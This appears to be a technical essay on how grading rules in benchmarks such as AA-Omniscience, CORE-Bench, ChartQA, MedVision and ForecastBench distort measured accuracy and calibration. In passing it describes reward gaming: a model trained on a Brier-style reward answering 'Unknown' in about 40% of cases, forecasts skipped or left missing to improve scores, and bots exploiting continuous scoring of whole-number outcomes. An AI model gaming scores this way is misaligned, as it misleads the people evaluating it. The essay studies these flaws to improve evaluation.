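Results also vary with the grader. Inspect Evals lets users choose the grader model, but by default the model under test grades its own answers. When Chhikara had models judge their own answers, the smaller ones often misclassified responses and tended not to use the "not attempted" grade. A calibration comparison where every model grades itself would mix errors in answering with errors in grading.

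### Partial answers in AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a factual test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, adds a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but have the wrong level of detail. One example question asks for the heating value of a type of coal product to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and an answer of 25 is partially correct.

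Under SimpleQA's rule, 25 would be incorrect, because it does not match 24.8 to the last significant figure. With a 1% margin, the accepted range would be about 24.55 to 25.05, and 25 would be correct. One answer can therefore get three different grades. Unlike most of SimpleQA's numerical questions, this one specifies how precise the answer must be.

The grading prompt is less clear about answers with too much detail. It accepts 100.2 million for a reference answer of 100 million but marks 28.1 million as only partially correct for a reference answer of 28 million, although both answers add one decimal place. The prompt also keeps SimpleQA's faulty height example, which accepts 1.75 metres for a reference answer of 1.73.

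Version numbers have to match exactly. When the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library, the prompt marks "1.5" incorrect, even though it describes that answer as "correct but incomplete". This would be a partial answer by the general definition.

The test doesn't ask for confidence. It instead tells the model to say so if it doesn't know the answer, and measures how well the model chooses between answering and declining. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and declined answers, the two main measures are

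$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score, called the Omniscience Index in the original paper, subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. In the example with the normal distribution, the model should decline if the tolerance is 5 and answer if it is 10. The tolerance therefore affects whether a model should answer as well as how confident it should be.

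The F1 score has a much lower threshold for guessing. Wei and colleagues show that guessing always raises the expected score if the answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, but the formula implies that on a long test it does so whenever the chance exceeds half the model's current F1. For a model with an F1 of 40%, the threshold is 20%. With a tolerance of 5, the same model should therefore guess on SimpleQA and decline on AA-Omniscience.

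The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right. It does not measure calibration error, because it is calculated without the model's confidence in each answer. It also changes with accuracy as well as with the tendency to guess. If a model learns the answer to a question it used to decline, the denominator shrinks and the rate rises.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, which covers a revised set of 3,000 questions, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first in December 2026, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. These figures imply that about 12% of its answers were incorrect and the other 9% were partially correct or declined, so its hallucination rate was about 57%. The lowest rate on the page is 4%, for two Gemini 4 models.

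### Moving the partial answers

Partial answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not in the numerator, so they have the same effect on it as declined answers. To see how much this choice matters, consider two invented models that each answer 100 questions. Model A has 79 correct, 12 incorrect, 3 partial and 6 declined answers, which is consistent with the published figures for Claude Fable 5.2. Model B is much more cautious, with 50 correct, 2 incorrect, 6 partial and 42 declined:

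| Partial answers count as | A: hallucination rate | A: net score | B: hallucination rate | B: net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial or declined | 57% | 67 | 4% | 48 |
| Correct | 67% | 70 | 4.5% | 54 |
| Incorrect | 71% | 64 | 16% | 42 |

Counting partial answers as incorrect quadruples Model B's hallucination rate. Model B would still look far more cautious than Model A, but the same change could easily reverse the ranking of two cautious models.

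A more lenient rule also raises the hallucination rate. When partial answers are graded as correct, they leave the denominator, so the same 12 wrong answers make up a larger share of it. Model A's accuracy and net score improve while its hallucination rate gets worse, even though its answers have not changed.

This can affect a widely used ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in the firm's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. If partial answers counted as correct, Model A would gain 0.3 index points from accuracy and lose about 0.5 from the hallucination rate, for a net loss of almost 0.2. Model B would gain nearly 0.6.

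Changing the grader can also move answers between categories. Jackson and colleagues originally used a Gemini 2.5 Flash model because, of the models they tried, its grades agreed best with human grades. Artificial Analysis now uses GPT-5.6 Luna. The firm warns that scores on the revised test are not comparable with the old ones because the questions changed. The new grader is a second reason not to compare them, because it takes judgement to decide whether an answer like "1.5" for "1.5.0" is "partial" or "incorrect".

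One advantage of treating partial answers leniently is that a model can answer that the heating value is "about 25" when it is unsure of the decimal, without the penalty for a wrong answer. Under SimpleQA's rule, it would do better to guess a decimal. However, AA-Omniscience still gives a partial answer no more credit than a refusal. GRANOLA QA does give credit for such answers, because it accepts reference answers at several levels of detail.

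## CORE-Bench and ChartQA: tolerance too tight and too loose

SimpleQA Verified sets an accepted range for each numerical question, but many benchmarks apply one rule to all their numbers, which can be far too tight or far too loose. CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, rejected an answer of 96.12 because the reference answer had more decimals (96.124991...). ChartQA, a test of reading charts, accepts a year that is off by a century.

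Neither benchmark scores stated confidences, so their effects on calibration have to be calculated from accuracy.

### How CORE-Bench grades a number

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains 270 tasks based on 90 published papers in computer science, social science and medicine, with each paper used at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent gets the paper's code and a file of instructions. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as what a model's test accuracy was after ten rounds of training. It passes a task only if it answers every question correctly.

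Some programs give slightly different results each time because they use random numbers. To allow for this, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and computed a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. An answer inside the interval counts as right. With three runs, the standard formula is

$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30 \, s \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx \bar{x} \pm 4.97\,s$$

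where x̄ is the mean of the runs and s their standard deviation. If the runs give 81, 82 and 83, the interval goes from about 77 to 87, which is generous. But if all three runs give 96.124991, s is zero and the interval has no width, so even correct rounding puts an answer outside it.

Only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. The interval therefore gives a wide tolerance to a few questions and none to most of the numerical ones. An agent's result may also differ from the reference in a distant decimal place, because computers store numbers with limited precision.

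These errors have a larger effect when every answer must be right. Each paper has about two questions, so if the harness wrongly rejects 5% of right answers, an agent that gets both right still fails nearly 10% of the time.

### Re-scoring Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025 the benchmark's developers tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, their own scaffold. A scaffold is the software that lets a model run commands, read files and act on the results. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, then told them that the model did much better with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and that some of the grading was wrong. They checked the findings over three days and published a statement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, on December 3, 2025.

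The exact scores are on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard page, and the number of tasks follows from the percentages:

| Scaffold | Grading | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | original | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | original | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code | corrected by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

Of the 53-point gain, about 36 points came from the change of scaffold and about 18 from the grading corrections. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), the source of the 96.12 example, mentions both causes but gives only the first and last scores, so a reader could easily credit the grading corrections with far more of the gain than they produced.

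The split between grading and scaffold also depends on the order of the changes, because nobody published corrected grades for the CORE-Agent run. With Claude Code, the original grading rejected 7 of the 42 tasks that the agent had solved, or one in six. If it rejected solved tasks at the same rate in the CORE-Agent run, that agent solved about 23 tasks, not the 19 it was credited with. Grading would then account for only about 9 of the 53 points and the scaffold for the other 44.

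The developers say they re-marked eight tasks as correct and removed one whose code needed a dataset that was no longer online. Adding eight to the original 35 would give 43 of 44, or 97.7%. The published score matches 42 of 44, so one of the eight had probably passed already.

Some of the eight tasks failed because of tiny numerical differences, and others because the question allowed more than one reasonable interpretation. The statement does not give the number of each. Anthropic also mentions tasks involving randomness that nobody could reproduce exactly. The tolerance rule therefore caused an unknown part of the 18 points.

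The evidence that the old grading rejected right answers is good. An employee of the model's developer first reported the problem, but the benchmark's developers checked the responses themselves. However, they describe their manual checks as aimed at the tasks that remained unsolved, which would leave any wrong answers marked right uncorrected. They also published a corrected score for only one run, by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code has 62.2% on the leaderboard under the original grading, which is 16 points behind Opus 4.5 under the same grading but 33 points behind Opus 4.5's corrected score.

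The developers had not noticed these faults when the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks and there were few right answers to reject. The false-rejection rate may also have risen since then, because Claude Opus 4.5 often used a correct method that the developers had not expected.

If the model had stated 95% confidence on every task, the original grading would have made it look overconfident by 17 percentage points. After the corrections, its confidence would have matched its accuracy almost exactly.

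Agent benchmarks can have similar faults in their pass marks. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, in which agents were told to reach a certain score but got credit only for exceeding it. An agent that followed the instructions and stopped exactly at the target failed. Scoring can also be too lenient. According to the CORE-Bench statement, TauBench, another agent test, counted empty responses as successes.

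### ChartQA's 5% rule

*ChartQA* (2022) asks questions about charts and scores them by "relaxed accuracy". A predicted number p counts as right for a reference answer t if

$$\frac{|p - t|}{|t|} \le 0.05$$

ChartQA's tolerance for numeric answers comes from an earlier benchmark, PlotQA, and allows for small errors when software reads values off a chart. This makes sense for an unlabeled bar, whose height a person would also have to estimate. Non-numeric answers have to match exactly.

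The 5% tolerance also applies when the answer is a year. If the reference answer is 2000, the rule accepts anything from 1900 to 2100. On a chart that runs from 1990 to 2024, the two most distant years differ by less than 2%. A model asked when unemployment peaked could name any year on the axis and be marked right, so the false-acceptance rate for questions like this is effectively 100%.

The rule treats other numbers unevenly too. A whole number below 20 has to be exact, because an error of 1 is more than 5%. A reference answer of zero allows no error, and the formula would divide by zero without a special case. A version in *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) replaces the denominator with a tiny positive number to avoid this.

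Many ChartQA charts also print the value next to each bar or point. If a label reads 52 and the model answers 54, it has misread a printed number, but the error is under 4% and the answer passes. The numeric rule can also accept a year from the wrong decade. The text rule, by contrast, rejects the harmless plural "Females" when the reference answer is "Female".

Suppose a model can't tell whether a line peaks in 2008 or 2009 and states 50% confidence in its choice. That confidence is right for the question as asked, but the harness would accept either year, so over many such questions the model would appear underconfident by 50 points. The effect on the whole benchmark depends on how often the model gives a wrong year. If wrong years make up 4% of all its responses, measured accuracy is 4 points too high and overconfidence 4 points too low.

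### Later rules for charts

*EvoChart* (2024) objected that ChartQA's rule makes models look better than they are, since it would count 1995 and 2008 as the same answer. Its own benchmark, EvoChart-QA, labels each question in advance by whether the answer is printed on the chart or has to be estimated. It allows a 5% tolerance for estimated answers and none for printed ones.

*ChartQAPro* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to ChartQA, kept the 5% margin for most numbers but required years to be exact. It also gave partial credit for text, based on how many letters have to change to turn one answer into the other. "Females" now gets about 0.86 when the reference answer is "Female". But the measure compares only spelling, so "Iran" would get 0.75 when the answer is "Iraq".

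Partial credit also complicates calibration, because an answer that scores 0.75 is neither right nor wrong. A calibration test would have to set a cut-off score for counting text answers as correct, or ask the model for its expected score.

Models score much lower on the new benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 90.5% on ChartQA to 55.8% on ChartQAPro, and GPT-4o from 85.7% on ChartQA to 49.8% on EvoChart-QA. Neither drop shows the effect of the new rules alone, because the charts and questions are also different and generally harder. Masry and colleagues could have isolated the effect of requiring years to match exactly by grading the same responses with and without that rule, but they did not. Anyone with stored ChartQA responses could do this with little effort.

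*PlotPick* (2026) provides better evidence about the size of the percentage. It tested general vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on extracting data from figures. It compared them with DePlot, a model built to turn charts into tables, at tolerances of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. On PlotQA charts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 8.1 points behind DePlot at 1% but clearly ahead at 10%. Gemini 3 Flash tied with DePlot at 1% and led by 2.5 points at 10%.

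DePlot's score cannot rise when the tolerance shrinks, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 must have lost more than 10 points between the loosest and tightest rules. If its confidence in each answer stayed the same, its measured overconfidence would have risen by the same amount. *PlotPick* states that its main tolerance, 5%, was chosen after the results were known.

The ranking does not always depend on the tolerance. On a second set of charts, ChartX, most of the general models beat DePlot at every setting. *ChartAgent* (2025), which introduced an agent for reading charts, varied the tolerance on another benchmark and found that accuracy rose as the tolerance loosened, while its agent stayed first. But measured calibration may still change when the ranking doesn't, because every model's accuracy can shift without changing the order.

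Researchers still use several rules, sometimes for the same benchmark. For ChartQAPro:

- *SketchVL* (2026) requires exact years and has a model grader judge text by its meaning. Every item in a list must be right, whereas Masry and colleagues average the scores of the items.
- *Detecting and Understanding Ambiguity in Visualizations with Role-Playing Vision Language Model Interpretations* (2026) allows years to be off by one. Its model grader also treats 4%, 4 and 0.04 as equivalent, and malformed responses count as wrong.

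A one-year margin is reasonable when the axis labels only every fifth year, and too lenient when every year is printed.

*ParseBench-2* (2026), which tests the conversion of documents into structured data, narrows the margin to 1% for values on labelled charts unless the annotations specify another. That is a sensible limit for most quantities, but for a year it would still allow an error of about 20 years. A smaller percentage therefore does not solve the original problem, and the tolerance has to depend on the kind of number being graded.

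### What "success" means in MedVision

*MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025) shows that judging a grading change by how many answers the harness can read can be misleading. The benchmark asked vision-language models to locate organs and tumours in medical images, estimate the length and width of tumours, and measure angles and distances. The prompt told the models to put their final numbers inside a pair of answer tags, and the original parser read only the text inside those tags.

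The parser missed many complete answers, such as numbers in a box or after the word "Answer". Yao and colleagues therefore had a second model, Gemma 4, read every response again. It sees only the text of the response, without the image or the reference answer, and has to quote the sentence that states the final answer. The software then:

1. checks that the quoted sentence really occurs in the response;
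2. reads the numbers from the response itself, at the place of the quote;
3. accepts them only if they agree with the numbers that Gemma 4 reported.

The second model can add an answer only when the original parser found none, and it cannot introduce a number that the first model never wrote. It could still quote an intermediate result instead of the final one. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* documentation describes checking for this by comparing the two parsers on responses that both can read. Another medical imaging test, described in *Beyond Medical Diagnostics* (2026), takes the first matching value as the predicted volume, which is riskier if a response shows its working.

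For tumour measurements by Llama 3.2 Vision, the success rate rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. This sounds like an enormous improvement, but "success" only means that the parser found the required number of values, which for a tumour is two. The values can be completely wrong. The last column below gives the share of all responses whose average error was within 10% of the true size:

| Model | Readable, original parser | Readable, after re-parsing | Within 10% of the true size |
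|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 14.5% | 97.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | 16.4% | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| MedDr (40B) | 53.7% | 87.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 98.9% | 98.9% | 16.8% |
| MedVision-V0 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 23.5% |

Llama's measurements were off by more than 300% on average. Re-parsing made 83% more of its responses readable, but could have raised its accuracy at a 10% tolerance by at most 0.7 points. If Llama had stated 90% confidence for every answer, it would have appeared overconfident by about 89 to 90 points with either parser. Gemma 4 and the researchers' own MedVision-V0, which had the best measurements, had followed the format all along.

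Re-parsing matters more when a model is often right. On angles and distances, it raised the share of GLM-4.6V's answers that could be read from 50.8% to 88.5%, and about 17% of all its answers were within 10% of the truth. If the recovered answers were as accurate as the others, the original parser would have marked only about 10% of all answers correct. Re-parsing would then lower measured overconfidence by 7 points, much less than the 38-point rise in readable answers.

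Yao and colleagues describe the success rate as a measure of how well a model follows instructions. That fits the original parser, which required the tags. After re-parsing, the rate mostly measures whether the model stated an answer, and the difference between the two rates shows how often it used the wrong format. The average errors include only readable responses, so with the original parser, Llama's average would have been based on about one response in seven.

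### Opposite errors in the calibration figure

CORE-Bench reports accuracy and cost, ChartQA and ChartQAPro report accuracy, and MedVision reports readability and measurement error. None of them collects confidences for scoring. ChartQAPro's direct prompts require the model to write the final answer "without any additional text", so a researcher would have to change the prompt to get a stated confidence.

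If they did collect confidences, a tight rule and a loose one would distort calibration in opposite directions, and at different levels of accuracy. The table assumes a perfectly calibrated model. The tight rule rejects one in six right answers, as CORE-Bench's original grading did for Claude Opus 4.5, and accepts no wrong ones. The loose rule accepts one in six wrong answers, an invented rate chosen for comparison, and rejects no right ones. Positive figures mean apparent overconfidence:

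| True accuracy and confidence | Tight rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +3.3 points | −13.3 points |
| 50% | +8.3 points | −8.3 points |
| 80% | +13.3 points | −3.3 points |
| 95% | +15.8 points | −0.8 points |

As models improve, tight tolerance rules distort the figure more and loose ones distort it less. That fits the history of CORE-Bench, whose faults became obvious only when an agent had solved nearly all of its tasks. A loose rule can still matter at high accuracy because it marks a sixth of the remaining errors as correct.

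The rows can also represent confidence groups within a single test, if grading errors are equally common in each group. A loose rule then makes a model look most underconfident on its lowest-confidence answers. If a researcher pooled equal numbers of answers from a tight and a loose benchmark, and the model were right half the time on both, it would look perfectly calibrated overall, even though the figure for each benchmark was off by more than 8 points.

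## Forecasting benchmarks: numeric outcomes, intervals and missing forecasts

CORE-Bench and ChartQA score answers but don't collect the model's confidence in them. In many forecasting benchmarks, the answer is a probability. This gives researchers data on confidence, but a harness can also change that confidence directly by capping a forecast, misreading its units or filling in a missing one.

### Four kinds of forecast

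*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that releases 1,000 questions about future events every two weeks. The questions come from prediction markets and from datasets that track variables such as share prices or protests. A model gives the probability of each event, and the harness computes the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome.

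Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores the model against the previous day's crowd forecast. If the crowd says 60% and the model says 70%, the model's score is 0.01. If the true chance is 60%, the same forecast will score 0.25 on average once the outcome is known. The extra 0.24 comes from chance and is the same for every forecaster, so it doesn't affect comparisons on the same questions. But if the crowd is wrong, a model with a better forecast gets a worse score than one that matches the crowd until the question resolves.

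The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, which includes tournaments for AI forecasting bots. On a question about a number, such as next month's average petrol price, a bot submits a probability distribution over the possible values. Metaculus knows of no other benchmark that evaluates such detailed distributions. The third edition of Bench to the Future, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, also scores uncertainty about numbers. It has 371 numeric questions and 2,015 yes-or-no questions.

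In FutureX (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), AI agents give answers instead of probabilities. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes FutureX's four levels: single-choice questions, questions with several right answers, open-ended questions about stable matters, and open-ended questions about volatile ones. In the version made from past questions, the levels make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the total score, according to *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026). If a looser matching rule raised the average score on the fourth level by 10 points, the total would rise by 4.

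In the fourth design, the model writes a short answer in its own words and gives the probability that the answer is right. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind from news articles and used a model to grade the answers.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die, where the true chance is about 17%. One simple rule pays forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. The logarithmic score, or log score, pays the natural logarithm of that probability:

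| Stated chance of a six | Average score, simple rule | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.51 |

Under the simple rule, a forecaster does better by saying 5% than by telling the truth. Under the log score, the honest forecast does best. The Brier score is also proper. If an event has probability *b* and the forecaster says *p*, the average Brier score is

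$$(p - b)^2 + b(1 - b)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster gets the lowest (best) score at *p* = *b*.

A benchmark can also collect probabilities without scoring them. On the yes-or-no questions of Bench to the Future, *Diverse by Reasoning* gives one point if the prediction matches the outcome and zero otherwise. Under that rule, a forecast of 51% scores the same as one of 99%, so the score doesn't measure calibration.

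### Three scores for a number

Suppose a model forecasts a share price and spreads its probability evenly between $50 and $60.

For a continuous outcome, the log score is the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at that outcome. The density here is 0.1 per dollar between $50 and $60, so the forecast scores ln 0.1 = −2.30 if the price falls in that range. If the price falls outside it, the density is zero and the forecast scores minus infinity.

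The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole distribution with the outcome:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \bigl(F(y) - \mathbf{1}[y \ge x]\bigr)^2\,dy$$

F(y) is the forecast probability that the price is at most y, and the second term is 1 for values of y at or above the outcome and 0 below it. If the price turns out to be $58, the CRPS is $1.73. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS is the absolute error.

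The interval score needs only a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*, which should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α:

$$\text{interval score} = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

Here *d* is the distance from the outcome to the nearest limit if the outcome falls outside the interval, and zero otherwise. The model's central 80% interval (α = 0.2) runs from $51 to $59. A price of $58 gives a score of 8, the width of the interval. A price of $62 is $3 above the upper limit, which adds 30 to the score.

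| Actual price | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) | Interval score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | −2.30 | 0.83 | 8 |
| $58 | −2.30 | 1.73 | 8 |
| $62 | −∞ | 5.33 | 38 |

All three scores are proper, but they reward different features of a forecast. The log score depends only on the density at the outcome, so this forecast gets the same penalty for a price of $61 as for one of $90. The CRPS takes into account how close the forecast came to the outcome. The interval score uses only two points of the distribution, here the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the shape between them doesn't affect it.

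Metaculus considered scores that use the whole distribution, which have the advantage of being sensitive to location, but it uses logarithmic scores. FutureSearch uses the ranked probability score, which is related to the CRPS and adds up squared differences over ordered categories. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. On one set of past numeric questions, Metaculus's Community Prediction had a better CRPS than its more elaborate Metaculus Prediction (0.096 against 0.103) but a worse log score (0.842 against 0.969).

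### Points for a close answer

A benchmark that asks for a single number can give a point if the answer is within a set tolerance of the outcome. This rewards the model for giving the number most likely to fall within that tolerance, which may be far from a sensible summary of its belief.

Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a strike will stop a factory completely. Otherwise, the factory's output will be between 80 and 120 units, with every value equally likely. With a tolerance of 5 units, an answer of 0 has a 40% chance of earning the point, and an answer of 100 has a 15% chance. With a tolerance of 20, an answer of 100 has a 60% chance, so it becomes the better answer even though the model's belief hasn't changed.

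The rule also gives the same score to two models that both answer 100, even if one puts nearly all its probability between 95 and 105 and the other spreads it from 50 to 150. Partial credit for near misses doesn't help, because both models would still get the same score. If each model also stated the probability that its answer was within the tolerance, as in the normal-distribution example for SimpleQA, a proper scoring rule could test that probability but not the rest of the distribution.

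### Free-text forecasts

Chandak and colleagues used language models to turn news articles into forecasting questions, including about 52,000 for training. A sample question, from after the training period, asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. The model gives its best guess and a probability *q* that the guess is right. The score is a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

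$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 - (1 - q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the guess has probability *b* of being right, the average score is 2*bq* − *q*². This is highest at *q* = *b*, where it equals *b*². The rule therefore rewards both an honest probability and the guess most likely to be right.

On hard questions, however, guessing earns little more than answering "Unknown". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns 0. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model with this score as its only reward, it wrote "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its responses. They then added one point for each right answer, which raises the average reward for the 10% guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" responses fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

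Responses such as "Unknown" can also make a model look better calibrated, because scoring them as wrong answers with 0% confidence adds no calibration error. If a model's calibration error is 10 points on the 60% of questions it answers and it responds "Unknown" to the rest, its error over the whole test is 6 points.

Grading errors seem to be a smaller problem here. Chandak and colleagues used one model grader for training and another for testing. The two gave the same verdict on about 97% of responses, and the verdicts were right in at least 95% of manually checked cases.

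The questions were also easy to grade, because most answers were names or places of one to three words and the researchers removed questions with numeric answers. Filtering by answer type cut the training pool from 150,500 questions to 62,279. When they tested their model on FutureX, they again left out numeric questions and kept 86 with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers. Grading therefore never required a numeric tolerance, and their good calibration results apply only to non-numeric answers.

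### Capping, rounding and misreading a forecast

A single log score of minus infinity would permanently make a forecaster's average minus infinity, so Metaculus restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. This barely affects calibration error, because it moves a forecast by at most 0.1 percentage points. A tighter cap could make an overconfident model look underconfident. For example, if a model gives 100% to a group of events and 97% of them happen, it is overconfident by 3 points. If the harness reduced those forecasts to 95%, the model would look underconfident by 2 points.

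For numeric questions, Metaculus scales the question's range to a width of 1, then adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast. In the share example, if the range runs from $0 to $100, the forecast would score ln 0.01 = −4.61 at a price of $62 instead of minus infinity. Because this adds some probability to the tails, the best forecast to submit is slightly narrower than the forecaster's true belief.

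When an outcome falls outside a question's range, Metaculus treats it as a yes-or-no event and scores only the total probability the forecaster put beyond that limit. If the range ends at $100 and the price goes higher, someone who expected $101 gets the same score as someone who expected $1,000, as long as both put the same total probability above $100. The score therefore doesn't test how forecasters spread their probability beyond the limit.

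Rounding can affect scores even when the forecast is read correctly. The number of aircraft that Airbus delivers in a month must be a whole number, but FutureEval originally treated some questions like this as continuous. A bot could then concentrate its probability on whole numbers and leave the gaps between them empty. Quadrupling the density at the outcome this way would add about 69 points to the bot's score on that question, because the platform multiplies the log score for numeric questions by 50. The organizers now convert such questions to a discrete format, which removes the advantage.

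Mistakes with units can lower a score much more. If a bot gives a petrol price in cents when the question asks for dollars, nearly all its probability is in the wrong place. On Metaculus' Baseline scale, where 0 means no better than chance, the lowest possible score for a numeric forecast is −230. The median score is +14, so it would take more than 16 typical forecasts to make up for one such mistake. In FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament, however, the software rejected numeric forecasts with almost no probability inside the range. A bot that did not replace a rejected forecast would score 0, so the worst errors could leave its total unchanged.

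Misreading a probability also causes large scoring errors. If a model writes "0.7" to mean 70%, the harness parses it as 0.7% and the event happens, the Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.99 and the log score drops from −0.36 to −4.96. "1" is even more ambiguous, since it could mean 1% or 100%. The prompt for Metaculus' own bots avoids this by specifying a final line with a percentage between 0 and 100.

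A harness that builds a distribution from percentiles can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model's forecast is a normal distribution and the model outputs its 10th and 90th percentiles, but the harness treats them as the 5th and 95th. The reconstructed distribution is then 22% too narrow. If the model's original forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the harness's 95% intervals will contain the outcome only about 87% of the time.

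### When a forecast is missing

Karger and colleagues require every model to forecast every question and treat a missing forecast as the model's error. On questions from datasets, they replace the missing forecast with 50%.

Suppose a model forecasts 100 such events, gives each a 20% chance, and 20 happen. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.160. Now suppose that 10 of its forecasts are lost, including those for two of the events that happened, and the harness records them as 50%. In this group, the average forecast is 50% but only 20% of the events happen, a gap of 30 points. The group is a tenth of the sample, so the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 3 points:

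$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3$$

The Brier score gets worse too, rising to 0.9 × 0.160 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.169. If the harness dropped the missing forecasts instead, both figures would stay the same in this example, but a model could improve its score by skipping hard questions.

When a benchmark counts missing forecasts as 50%, a very overconfident model scores better the more forecasts it fails to submit. If a model gives 95% to events that happen 60% of the time, its average Brier score is 0.36, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25 (lower is better). If a tenth of its forecasts were missing, its calibration error would also fall, from 35 percentage points to 32.5. Humanity's Last Exam counts a missing confidence as 100%, so blanks there usually make measured calibration worse.

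The 50% rule makes less sense for the half of ForecastBench's questions that combine two events. For these, the model gives a probability for each of the four combinations, such as the first event happening without the second. Exactly one of the four will occur, so if the harness sets each to 50%, the probabilities add up to 200%. A forecaster with no information would give 25% to each and have an average Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.25 under the 50% rule. One missing answer can also affect many forecasts, because a combined dataset question asks for all four probabilities at eight dates.

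For market questions, the harness replaces a missing forecast with the crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem too generous, but they did not want forecasters to gain an advantage by copying prices from the market websites. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the leaderboard, reports that 442 forecasters scored worse on resolved market questions than the market price they were given, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Most forecasters would therefore have improved their market scores by submitting nothing.

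These rules probably have little effect at the top of the leaderboard. Karger and colleagues report that the best models in their 2024 tests gave valid forecasts on every question. The rules are more likely to matter for weaker models, or for agents that sometimes crash before they answer.

FutureEval's tournaments give a missing forecast a score of 0. Their main score, the Peer score, compares each forecaster with the others on the same question, so 0 means average. Missing a question therefore helps a bot that usually does worse than average and hurts one that usually does better.

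### How often intervals contain the answer

A model's 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. The share that do is called coverage, and coverage below the stated level means overconfidence. In 2022, Andy Zou and colleagues published Autocast, a set of questions from forecasting tournaments, and IntervalQA, a set of numeric questions for testing whether models' intervals are calibrated. The numbers in IntervalQA span many orders of magnitude, so a fixed tolerance is useless for scoring them, but intervals still work.

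In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested language models on rough estimates, such as how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 test questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Each reference answer is a whole-number exponent of ten, so 3 stands for 1,000, and the model gives a lower and an upper exponent. Across several models, 99% confidence intervals contained the reference answer only about 65% of the time.

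For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the researchers also tried a second method. They asked for a single whole number, read the probabilities of the possible first tokens, and built intervals from those:

| Stated level | Coverage, intervals written by the model | Coverage, intervals from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Much of the apparent overconfidence comes from the method used to read the model's uncertainty. Switching to token probabilities reduced the shortfall from 27 points to 5 at the 90% level, but left a shortfall of 9 points at the 99% level.

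Rounding to whole powers of ten cannot explain the low coverage. A true value inside an interval stays inside when the value and both limits are rounded this way, so rounding can raise coverage but not lower it. A model could still lose points by misunderstanding the format, for example by writing 1000 instead of 3 for the third power of ten. Epstein and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

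Wrong reference answers are a more serious concern. One of the paper's four sample questions asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the reference answer is 13, meaning 10^13, or 10 trillion. But the state has an area of about 185 trillion square inches and a penny is three-quarters of an inch across, so a square grid would take about 330 trillion pennies. The answer should be 14 or 15, depending on the rounding convention. A model that gave an interval from 14 to 15 would be right but would be counted as overconfident.

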